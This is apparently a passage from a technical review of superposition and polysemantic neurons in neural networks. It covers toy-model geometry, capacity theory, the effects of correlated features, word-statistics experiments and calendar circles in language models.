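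A short calculation shows why. Take *I* ≤ 1. Dropping the extra feature and always outputting its average costs *I* times its variance, or $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Opposite directions fail only when both features are present. Each reading is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the cost is $(1+I)\,p^2/6$. Sharing is cheaper when

$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}.$$

The limit is *p* = 0.57 for equally important features and 0.16 when the extra feature has a tenth of the importance. At the limit, the two arrangements have equal loss, and the best arrangement switches directly from one to the other.

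Lower loss does not guarantee that the features can be recovered accurately enough to be useful. With opposite directions and this decoder, each feature has $R^2 = 1 - 2p/(4-3p)$, which reaches 0.9 only if *p* is at most about 0.17. When *p* is between 0.17 and 0.57, two equally important features overlap in the lowest-loss arrangement, but this decoder recovers them too inaccurately for the arrangement to count as superposition at a tolerance of 0.1.

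### Polygons and fractions of a dimension

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the networks settled into a few regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives, which is

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes *j* = *i*, so a feature at right angles to all others scores 1. A feature that shares a line with one opposite partner scores 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. For three directions at 120 degrees, each score is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. The measured fractions clustered around the values for these shapes:

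| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees. Larger arrangements often split into these pieces. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in one plane and an opposite pair on the remaining axis. Each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets 1/2, which adds up to three dimensions. Features in different pieces are at right angles, so they never interfere.

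Opposite pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity, probably in part because of geometry. At most 2*m* directions fit in *m* dimensions without a positive overlap between any two, and *m* opposite pairs reach that limit. Adding more features requires positive overlaps, which the ReLU removes only with the help of a negative bias.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes are partly peculiar to their toy model. When they made one feature of a pentagon rarer than the rest, the shape at first became distorted. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Training often failed to make this switch, so they trained each network several times, and their diagrams of the change show only the best results.

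### Giving the hidden layer neurons

These shapes do not explain polysemantic neurons, because the hidden coordinates of this autoencoder are arbitrary, as they are in the residual stream. To make the coordinates meaningful, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wf)$ and the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. They used ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. For each solution shown, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

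| *p* | Neurons with a single feature | Features on the remaining neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 on 2 neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 on 3 neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 on 4 neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 on 5 neurons |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 10 on 5 neurons |

When three features share two neurons, one feature activates both neurons and each of the others activates one. In the sparsest case, every feature activates two neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each of the ten features can have its own pair. A single layer can therefore contain both clean and polysemantic neurons, and changing sparsity alone can change the proportion.

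Elhage and colleagues point out that this variant has a serious weakness, because copying features gives the network no use for the hidden ReLU. If the neurons have offsets, training makes the offsets positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where they behave linearly. Without offsets, a network with enough features can produce the same effect by averaging over them. Elhage and colleagues therefore moved on to computing absolute values, a task that needs the nonlinearity.

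### Capacity as a limited budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the fraction $C_i$ a feature's capacity. They prove that the capacities in a layer add up to at most *m*, so training has to divide a limited total among the features. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity would help equally for every feature that shares dimensions, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if, even at that point, more capacity would help by more than this common amount. It gets no capacity if, even starting from zero, more would help by less.

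Whether sharing happens at all depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature *i*. Each of its *m* neurons squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output adds up the squares and a constant. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

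$$(k-1)\sum_i \big(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 ,$$

where *k* is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$. Kurtosis is high when most of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The first sum measures how badly the network gets the wanted squares, and the second comes from unwanted products such as $x_1x_2$. A high kurtosis makes the unwanted products relatively unimportant.

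If the lengths of the directions are the best ones for the given capacities, the gain from a little more capacity for feature *i* is

$$2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{2 + (k-3)\,C_i}\right)^2 .$$

When the kurtosis *k* is above 3, the gain falls as $C_i$ grows, so the best allocation spreads capacity over several features. When *k* is below 3, the gain rises, so the best allocation gives each of the *m* most important features a full dimension and the rest nothing. When *k* is exactly 3, the gain is constant, and equally important features can share capacity in any proportion.

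Sparsity multiplies a feature's kurtosis *k* by 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the feature is present. For values uniformly distributed around zero, *k* is 1.8/*p*, so sharing becomes possible below *p* = 0.6. For values of only 1 and −1, *k* is 1/*p* and the limit is 1/3. Even this simple model therefore has no general threshold for how sparse features must be.

Suppose six features with uniformly distributed values share three neurons, *p* is 0.1, and five of the features have importance 1. Then *k* is 18. Under the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues, the sixth feature gets no capacity if its importance is below 0.18, shares dimensions with other features if it is between 0.18 and 2.1, and gets a full dimension if it is above 2.1. Numerical experiments with ReLU and GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, gave diagrams of the same general form, though the exact threshold of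 3 is specific to the quadratic case.

The derivation assumes that features are independent, so the 2 in front of the second sum is correct only if two features occur together as often as chance predicts. If features with random signs occur together twice as often as that, the penalty on their overlap doubles, and the loss gains another term that links errors on different features.

Two networks with equal capacities can differ in how polysemantic their neurons are. In the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, the features that share dimensions tend to form small groups, and after a suitable rotation of the axes each neuron or small set of neurons handles only a few features. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group, and they spread over many neurons under any rotation. Scherlis and colleagues concluded that a network's architecture can affect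 how many features a typical polysemantic neuron mixes.

### A spectral theory of the shapes

Ivanov and colleagues derive the grouping from the frame operator, $F = WW^\top$. This matrix has one row and column per dimension, and reordering the features does not change it. *F* only stretches its eigenvectors, each by a factor called its eigenvalue, and an eigenspace contains all the directions with the same eigenvalue. A feature that lies in one eigenspace with eigenvalue λ has capacity $\|w_i\|^2/\lambda$. For a triangle in a plane plus an opposite pair on a third axis, the eigenvalues are 3/2 and 2, so the capacities are 2/3 and 1/2.

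When a layer uses its whole capacity budget, every feature must lie in a single eigenspace. To see why, let $a_{ie}$ be the share of feature *i*'s squared length that lies in eigenspace *e*. Then

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\sum_e a_{ie}\lambda_e} \;\le\; \|w_i\|^2 \sum_e \frac{a_{ie}}{\lambda_e},$$

because the reciprocal of an average is at most the average of the reciprocals. Adding up the right-hand side over all features gives exactly the number of dimensions in use. The capacities can therefore reach the total only if the two sides are equal for every feature, which requires that no feature be spread over different eigenvalues.

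Scherlis and colleagues had already proved an equivalent result about groups of features. The spectral version is easier to apply to a weight matrix whose groups are unknown. Ivanov and colleagues also use it to classify the known shapes by their symmetries. Eigenvalues alone would not be enough for this classification, because two triangles in separate planes have the same eigenvalue and together fill one four-dimensional eigenspace. The theorem applies only when the budget is fully used, which is true of the toy networks but may not be true of larger ones.

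### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues gave networks enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and some neurons still became polysemantic. They attribute this to random starting weights combined with either a penalty on the network's activity or noise in its neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity*, the team's preliminary report, gives the detailed argument for the penalty's role.

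The network is again an autoencoder with one matrix and a ReLU on its output, but it has no offsets and at least as many neurons as features. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The loss includes a small penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activity. This penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights at the same rate, while reducing the reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear until only one neuron represents each feature, usually the one where the feature's random initial weight was largest.

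The chance that two given features start with the same favourite neuron is 1/*m*. With *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of such collisions is

$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2m}.$$

When two features share a neuron, their weights have the same sign in half of the cases. Each feature then causes a false reading of the other, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the false readings are negative and the output ReLU removes them. The loss then doesn't push the features apart, and they keep sharing the neuron. The final number of polysemantic neurons should therefore be about $d^2/4m$.

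For 256 features, this predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and four in a layer of 4,096. Simulations over this range of widths followed the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. Accidental sharing disappears slowly as a layer grows. By the same formula, the expected number of polysemantic neurons for 256 features falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,000 neurons.

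Two features never appear in the same input in this set-up, so sharing a neuron by accident does unusually little harm. A reader who commented on the preliminary report raised this objection and predicted much less polysemanticity if features did appear together. The authors agreed that this needs testing, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. In the earlier calculation for two present-or-absent features in opposite directions, sharing a neuron adds only 0.0002 to the error if the features are independent with *p* = 0.01, while losing one of them adds 0.01. Training would therefore favour separating them, but only weakly.

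The hidden neurons in this model also have no ReLU, so one feature can make a neuron's output positive and the other can make it negative. A ReLU neuron in a transformer's MLP couldn't separate two features this way, because its output is never negative. The paper suggests that features could share a neuron harmlessly in other ways, for example if they occur in different contexts and the rest of the network uses the context to tell them apart. The simulations don't test this. They show that polysemantic neurons can form without a shortage of neurons, but not how common such accidental polysemanticity is in ordinary networks.

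### Attempts to reduce the mixing

If some mixing is accidental, a different training run should be able to produce a network that avoids it and performs just as well. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that this can happen. They compressed 512 sparse features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix and trained a network to recover them. On average, eight features were present at a time. In the main comparison, the network's hidden layer had 1,024 ReLU neurons, so there were fewer input dimensions than features but more neurons than features.

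Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as clean if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed responses to the individual features. Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of clean neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one clean neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly clean ones. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

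The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative offsets, so Jermyn and colleagues tried starting all offsets near −1, which kept every neuron inactive at first. A mild pull towards zero then raised the offsets until the neurons began to respond and learn. The researchers switched off this pull for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tried, with slightly lower loss. Adding neurons also produced more monosemantic ones, but required more computation.

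Even in the cleanest networks, about 64 neurons, roughly the number of input dimensions, still responded to most features. Together they compute a linear correction that adjusts the network's confidence in its output. These neurons seem to be polysemantic because of what they compute, so neither a shortage of neurons nor a random collision explains them well.

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, increased the number of neurons without adding connections. Their simplest task has 32 inputs, each true or false, in eight groups of four called clauses. The answer is yes if all four inputs in at least one clause are true. They trained a network with eight hidden neurons, then split each neuron in two, dividing its inputs between the halves. They removed the smallest weights to keep the number of non-zero parameters the same, then continued training both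 the split and the unsplit networks.

The unsplit network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two while keeping each clause's inputs together raised this to 99.4%, and splitting at random raised it to 88.7%. Splitting by clause gives the network information about which inputs belong together, so random splitting is the fairer test of whether more neurons help. Kong and colleagues attribute the gain from random splitting to fewer collisions between clauses. Two clauses can collide on a neuron only if all eight of their inputs reach it. Halving each neuron's inputs makes this about 256 times less likely, but there are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128.

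Random splitting can also separate a clause's inputs. If eight neurons were each split independently at random, roughly 40% of clauses would have no half-neuron that receives all four of their inputs. This may explain much of the gap between random splitting and splitting by clause. Across the wider experiments, splitting generally helped most when there were many clauses per neuron, but the gains levelled off beyond about 16 clauses for eight neurons. Splitting also raised accuracy in several image classifiers.

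Kong and colleagues interpret the example as a network limited by clauses sharing neurons, but eight neurons are enough for eight clauses. A neuron with four weights of 1 and an offset of −3 responds only when its whole clause is true, and eight such neurons solve the task perfectly. The unsplit network failed because training did not find that solution, so splitting helped at least partly by making training easier. Their experiments with more clauses than neurons are better evidence about the effect of having too few neurons. But splitting in those experiments also makes the connections sparser as well as adding neurons, and either change could help.

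### Telling shortage from accident

A neuron with a weight of 1 for one feature and −1 for another can result from a shortage of neurons or from an accident of the random start. In an autoencoder with twice as many features as dimensions, storing features in opposite pairs uses the limited dimensions well. In the network of Lecomte and colleagues, the same two weights are left over from the random start. The neuron responds identically in both cases, so studying it alone can't show which explanation is correct. Knowing which kinds of features it mixes may not help either. Features that rarely occur together add the least error when combined, so they are the best ones to combine when neurons are scarce, but training also does the least to separate them if they were combined by accident.

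Overlap between feature directions doesn't by itself show superposition. The accidental pairs overlap completely, and the output ReLU recovers both features, yet the layer as a whole holds no more features than it has neurons. The autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues meets a stricter test, because it has more recoverable features than dimensions when the features are sparse enough. It is weaker evidence that later layers can use the features, since its output only has to copy them. The networks of Scherlis and colleagues use their features to compute a sum of squares, and those of Kong and colleagues use theirs to classify inputs.

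Widening the layer is a less decisive test of what causes mixing than it first appears, because it reduces both kinds. Mixing caused by a shortage of neurons is no longer necessary once there are as many neurons as features. Accidental mixing declines only in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of neurons, so it can persist far beyond that point. Telling the two apart this way requires knowing the number of features, which is easy in a toy network but very hard in a language model.

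Retraining at the same width avoids that problem. If another run reaches the same loss with fewer polysemantic neurons, as in Jermyn and colleagues' experiments, then a shortage of neurons did not force the extra polysemanticity. Failing to find such a run is weaker evidence, because a cleaner solution may exist that training rarely reaches. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether a network's finished weights could ever be enough to distinguish the two causes, or whether one also needs a record of its training.

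## Experiments with correlated features

The toy networks described so far learned from independent features, or from inputs with only one feature each. Real features occur in groups, and experiments that build such groups into the data show that grouping changes which directions overlap. Depending on the width of the layer and the task, a network may represent related features separately, use one as evidence for another, or no longer distinguish them.

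### Pairs that always or never occur together

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy autoencoder on two kinds of linked features. Features in a correlated set are either all present or all absent, and when present, each takes its own random value between 0 and 1. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is present at a time.

When the network stored two anti-correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, it gave the features of each pair opposite directions. This is the ideal use of opposite directions, since the two features of a pair are never active together. With two correlated pairs, the network still stored all four features in two dimensions, but it placed the features of each pair at right angles. Each feature was then opposite a member of the other pair, with which it was seldom active.

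Three correlated pairs of features can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. Their six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. Six independent features do not form this shape. Neighbours in a regular hexagon overlap by 0.5, which would normally cause false readings. The overlap can't cause them between features that always occur together, because whenever one is present, the other should have a positive reading too.

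If the features become common enough, this arrangement also breaks down, and the network gives both members of a pair the same direction, storing only their principal component, $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt2$. Elhage and colleagues saw this happen one pair at a time. No pair had merged when each was present in 5% of inputs or fewer, one had merged between about 5% and 15%, two between 15% and 20%, and all three from about 25%. For rare pairs of this kind, the sum carries seven eighths of the pair's variance, so merging them loses little on average, but it does lose the difference between the two values. Even with a whole dimension to itself, a merged pair allows an $R^2$ of at most 0.875 for each feature, just below the 0.9 needed at a tolerance of 0.1.

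Larger networks showed the same patterns. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, each set formed its own almost orthogonal basis. The layer as a whole held twice as many features as dimensions, but inputs that contained only one of the sets caused almost no interference. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks do this too, methods such as PCA might be safe to use on a narrow enough class of inputs, even in a layer that is in superposition overall.

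Correlation determines which features share dimensions in these networks, but it does not prevent superposition as long as some features rarely occur together.

### Whether separately trained networks agree

If all features are independent and equally important, swapping any two of them leaves the loss unchanged. Chance then determines which features end up opposite each other, so two networks trained from different random weights should pair them differently. Elhage and colleagues noted that researchers could then detect polysemantic neurons by comparing several networks and looking for neurons whose mixtures of features differ. They doubted that this would work, because correlations favour some groupings over others.

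*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) measures how strong this effect is. The network receives evidence for each of several classes and must identify the class with the most total evidence. The evidence passes through a layer with a third as many dimensions as there are classes. The network has separate weights into and out of this layer, and its basic form has no ReLU.

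They trained ten networks on each of three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, the inputs came in pairs that were active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring: each sample had a random phase φ, and the inputs for class *j* out of *K* were active with probability

$$p_j = p_{\text{base}} + A\cos(\varphi + 2\pi j/K),$$

so classes close together on the ring were often active in the same sample. For every two networks, Stevinson and colleagues listed the cosine similarities between all pairs of class directions and calculated the correlation between the two lists. A score of 1 means that the networks agree on which classes lie close together and which lie far apart.

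| Classes | Dimensions | Independent | Paired | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Pairing puts the members of each pair at right angles but leaves the pairs free to turn relative to one another, and this freedom accounts for most of the arrangement in larger networks. The ring fixes the order of all the classes, so even networks with 90 classes largely agree. When networks agree more, small changes to the input that fool one network also fool another more often. This happened in 5% of cases with independent inputs, 33% with paired inputs and 98% with the ring.

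Packing is therefore arbitrary only to the extent that the data do not determine it. This weakens one argument for clean neurons. Several networks may mix the same two features because the features are statistically related in the same way in each network's training data, and not because they share a meaning. However, the scores do not show that the networks have similar neurons, because they compare only the angles between directions, and rotating the whole layer leaves those angles unchanged.

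Image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, networks with two dimensions in that layer agreed almost perfectly on the order of the classes, with a score of 0.99, and networks with ten dimensions scored 0.80. Each image has only one label, so labels that occur together can't be the cause. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the agreement to similarities in what earlier layers compute, which make some classes easy to confuse. When they started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 came close to 100% and the order of the classes was random again, because there was too little confusion left to favour one order over another.

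### Real word statistics

Pairs and rings are very simple patterns of correlation. Prieto and colleagues wanted a known list of features with the complex correlations of real text, so they used words as the features. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing very common ones such as prepositions. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records a 1 for each word that appears in them and a 0 for each word that does not. This representation, called a bag of words, discards word order and the number of repetitions. They used 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for testing.

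Prieto and colleagues used the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues and compared it with a linear version, which has no ReLU and learns the principal components of the data.

The first, smaller test used 12 artificial features that stand for the months. Each sample is made by choosing a month, blurring its position on the calendar a little, and making each feature more likely to be present the closer it lies to that position. Neighbouring features therefore often occur together, while features half a year apart rarely do. The linear network always keeps as many principal components as it has dimensions, and the first two arrange the features in a circle.

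The ReLU network also arranged the 12 features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, and it matched the linear network most closely at two and three. From six to ten dimensions, it instead placed features that rarely occur together in opposite pairs. At 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features can form opposite pairs at right angles to one another, so the network seems to have switched to this better-known arrangement as soon as it fitted. With data built on a figure of eight or a sphere, the arrangement similarly changed from the shape of the data to a sparser pattern of overlaps.

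These correlated features stay separate, whereas the correlated pairs of Elhage and colleagues merged when the layer had too few dimensions. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the number of strong components. Three separate pairs have three equally strong components, one for the sum of each pair, and two dimensions cannot hold them all. The ring has two components that are much stronger than the rest, so even a two-dimensional layer can place all 12 features at different points.

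### Interference that helps

On the circle, much of a feature's reading comes from other features. Suppose that 12 directions lie evenly around a circle in a two-dimensional layer and that the weights are those of PCA. Their squares then add up to 2, so each direction has a squared length of 1/6. If every feature is measured from its average, the network reads January as

$$\tfrac16\big(\text{Jan} + 0.87\,(\text{Feb}+\text{Dec}) + 0.5\,(\text{Mar}+\text{Nov}) - 0.5\,(\text{May}+\text{Sep}) - 0.87\,(\text{Jun}+\text{Aug}) - \text{Jul}\big).$$

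January's own value supplies only a sixth of what is needed. If the months follow the seasonal pattern exactly, the other 11 months supply the remaining five sixths, which is the constructive interference that the low-rank calculation predicted. If all 12 months are equally active, their contributions cancel.

The two-dimensional representation works less well when the data only roughly follow the seasonal pattern. In the 12-feature test, each feature still depends partly on chance once the position in the calendar is fixed, so two dimensions can represent the season but not exactly which months appear. The errors include weak readings of absent months. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these, so a network can use helpful interference while filtering out harmful interference.

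Weight decay favours this solution because its squared weights add up to *m* instead of about *d*. With 10,000 words (*d*) and 200 dimensions (*m*), the sums differ by a factor of 50, although a real network would probably reduce this difference by ignoring rare words.

The trained word networks fit this account. With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words formed clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. A science cluster had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. Clustering was weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The clustering appeared in two-dimensional maps of the directions made by three different methods, so it probably isn't an artefact of one method.

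Words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 also formed meaningful clusters, so clusters do not show that the network has stored the words well. A network with little capacity can learn that a text is about astronomy and place all astronomical words near each other, while recording very little about which of those words the text contains. The resulting representation has an orderly geometry but fails the recoverability condition for superposition at any reasonable tolerance.

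### Months, Beatles and a count of words

In the Wikipedia data, January occurs more often with December and February than with August. A plot of the two leading components of this real month data also shows the 12 months in order around a circle. A ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions learned directions for the months that formed the same circle. A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, and no two month directions were at right angles, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition.

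That result is weaker than it sounds, because a linear decoder can easily separate twelve overlapping directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, whether or not the months are correlated. The circle shows only two dimensions, and Prieto and colleagues found further structure in a third. As they widened the layer, the month directions moved towards right angles and lost their order, while the less frequent Roman numerals kept theirs for longer.

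Individual words give better evidence that interference helps. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get their own dimensions. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network only one of these words as input, it recovered almost nothing, but on real text the same words had an $R^2$ above 0.5. The network reconstructed "Beatles" more accurately in context than alone in 81% of the test samples containing it. If interference were only noise, the network should have reconstructed the word best when it appeared alone.

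"Christmas" is more frequent and gave a reading of 0.2 on its own, where a perfect reading is 1. Words such as "December" and "day" raised it, and context again helped in 81% of cases. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, words such as "barometric" helped in every sample. The negative offset usually kept the reading at zero when the related words appeared without the target. The drawback is that the network reads a word poorly in an unusual context, which is the "Christmas in July" problem in a trained network.

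Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words a network with 800 dimensions stored in each way. It stored the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition, for a total of 4,595, or about 5.7 per dimension. The threshold was only 0.5, far below the 0.9 in the earlier example, and the remaining 5,400 or so words apparently fell short even of that.

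The count supports superposition with realistic correlations, but nearly all of the support comes from non-linear superposition. The 522 words that a linear decoder could read are fewer than the 800 dimensions, so on their own they do not show that the layer holds more features than dimensions. They are also the most frequent words, so the linear decoder may succeed either because related words help or because a frequent word has a dimension almost to itself.

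### Geometry that the task requires

Correlation can't explain every circle. For example, networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, arrange the numbers in circles even though no number occurs with any other more often than chance predicts. To account for such cases, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features.

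A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a word is "cat". Detecting such properties doesn't require the directions for different words to form any particular shape, so if they do, the shape must come from correlations and from having too few dimensions to give each feature its own. A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear decoder can estimate, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. If a network stores two such quantities for every item, plotting them produces a map or a circle, with or without superposition.

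Two experiments tested the idea. In the first, a network had to predict the compass direction, out of eight, from one of the 1,000 largest American cities to another. In the second, it had to add two numbers modulo 113. Each pair of cities or numbers appeared only once, which rules out correlations between them. A linear decoder trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so the network had learned where the cities are from compass directions alone.

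An intervention then showed that the networks use these quantities. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the coordinates in the city vectors and replaced the rest, over 90% of the dimensions, with its average, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed only the coordinates, it fell to 22.4%. For modular addition, accuracy was 100% before the intervention, 94.0% with only the relevant sines and cosines, and 3.1% without them.

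Prieto and colleagues propose using the data to tell the two kinds of geometry apart. A shape that matches how features occur together, as it does for the months, suggests superposition, while a shape that appears without such correlations suggests value-coding. This test works for their artificial tasks but is less clear for language, because January and February are close in time and also occur together in text. A network that stored the date as a value and one that merely compressed word statistics could both arrange the months in a circle.

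### Circles in language models

In the best-known example of circles in language models, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the days of the week and the months each form a ring in calendar order. Features with one direction each can also form a ring, as they do in the bag-of-words networks, where each feature is a separate word. The calendar rings therefore don't rule out the view of features as single directions, although some researchers took them as evidence against it because a position on a ring needs two coordinates.

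Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such rings mathematically. Their theory concerns word embeddings, which depend only on how often words occur near each other. For words *i* and *j*, these models approximately learn the leading components of a table with entries

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies. If the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, each row of the table is a shifted copy of the row above. The components of any such table are sine and cosine waves. If occurring together becomes exponentially less likely with distance, the amplitude of the waves that complete *n* cycles a year is

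$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where σ measures how slowly the association fades. The amplitude is largest for *n* = 1, so the two leading components are one sine and one cosine that each complete a single cycle, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Karkada and colleagues found good agreement with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of a large language model.

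They then deleted all the entries for pairs of months from the table and trained embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.) The information came from other seasonal words. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Checking how often the features in a shape occur with each other is therefore not enough to find out whether correlation explains the shape.

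*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) found the month circle in a smaller sample of 17 million words. The word "May" again needed filtering, because only about 16% of its occurrences appeared to refer to the month. Removing the rest raised the similarity between predicted and actual month vectors from 0.90 to 0.96. This sample also comes from Wikipedia, so it adds little evidence about other kinds of text.

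The theory of Karkada and colleagues supports the view that circles come from data statistics, but it weakens the link between circles and superposition. In its basic form, the theory assumes that the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, yet a circle still appears because the training goal is to make the vectors of associated words similar. In the autoencoder, the circle disappears when there are enough dimensions. The training of a language model does not exactly match either case, so a circle in a language model is not a sign that the model is short of dimensions.

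Maps pose a similar problem for value-coding. Karkada and colleagues show that when nearby places are mentioned together more often than distant ones, a linear decoder can recover their coordinates from word embeddings that weren't trained for navigation. So recovering coordinates with a linear decoder doesn't show that a model calculates with them. The removal experiment on the city network is much stronger evidence, and showing the same for a language model would require the same kind of test.

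*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) describes tests of this kind on the weekday circle in three language models, with the main results reported for Llama-3.1-8B. If the circle represented time as a continuous value, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, such as late on Monday. The researchers moved the model's activity along the circle at an early layer and measured the effect at a late one. The effect was small close to each day and grew rapidly in the gap before the next.

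Mentioning a time of day moved a weekday's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Remarks about the weather moved it about as far. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the representation up to halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. A direction outside the circle encoded early and late, and a change of the same size in that direction moved the prediction by one to two hours. Sentences that left the day uncertain mostly moved the activity from one of the days towards the centre, not into the gaps between days.

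These results fit seven presence-coding features better than one continuous value. They provide less evidence about why the seven form a circle, a question Gupta and colleagues do not try to settle. Weekdays are also an easy case for finding separate states, since there are only seven and each has its own word. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour to later work and caution that low sensitivity to small changes has not yet been established as a sign of a meaningful state.

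### How far the word experiments reach

Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder uses the same weights to write words into the layer and read them out. If two words overlap in the layer, reading one is therefore always affected by the other, and the network can only make that effect helpful or filter it out. A language model can learn to read a feature along a different direction from the one used to store it, which can cancel the effect of the overlap. Prieto and colleagues list networks with separate weights as future work.

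The task matters at least as much. An autoencoder can lower its loss by predicting "Beatles" from the names of the band's members, even if it retains almost no information about the word itself. Later layers of a language model may need information about whether the word was actually there. In Stevinson and colleagues' classification network, paired features moved to right angles, which they explain as a way to avoid interference between features that are often active together. Shi and colleagues point out that the effect of correlation depends on the distribution of the features and on the training objective, so neither result necessarily applies to a language model. They add that a method for recovering features may treat a network's merging of correlated features as a failure.

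Words are also stand-ins for features, chosen because the researchers can check them. Most of the properties that a language model computes are not words in its input, and nobody has a table of how often they occur together. The results also depend on the use of 20 lines or paragraphs per sample. Prieto and colleagues found that larger samples contain more active words but that fewer principal components explain 95% of the variance, and that a linear decoder can then reproduce more of the network's output. Shorter samples would allow less constructive interference.

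Two further experiments by Prieto and colleagues relax some of these conditions. Clusters and calendar circles appeared again when the samples were half as long and came from OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages. They also appeared in a two-layer transformer with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 16,000 words. But that transformer used the same weights for its input and output words, and its architecture is closer to a language model's than its task is, because it had to list all the words it had seen so far.

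## Experiments with few and many training examples

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy autoencoder on an unlimited supply of inputs, and the word networks were trained on 1.6 million samples. A network trained on a few examples has an easier task, because it only has to keep those examples apart. Each new combination of features adds a constraint, and an arrangement that was perfect for the old data may fail on the new combination.

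### Three features in a plane

The earlier example had three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Here, each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). To recover each feature, the decoder projects the activation vector onto that feature's direction and applies a ReLU.

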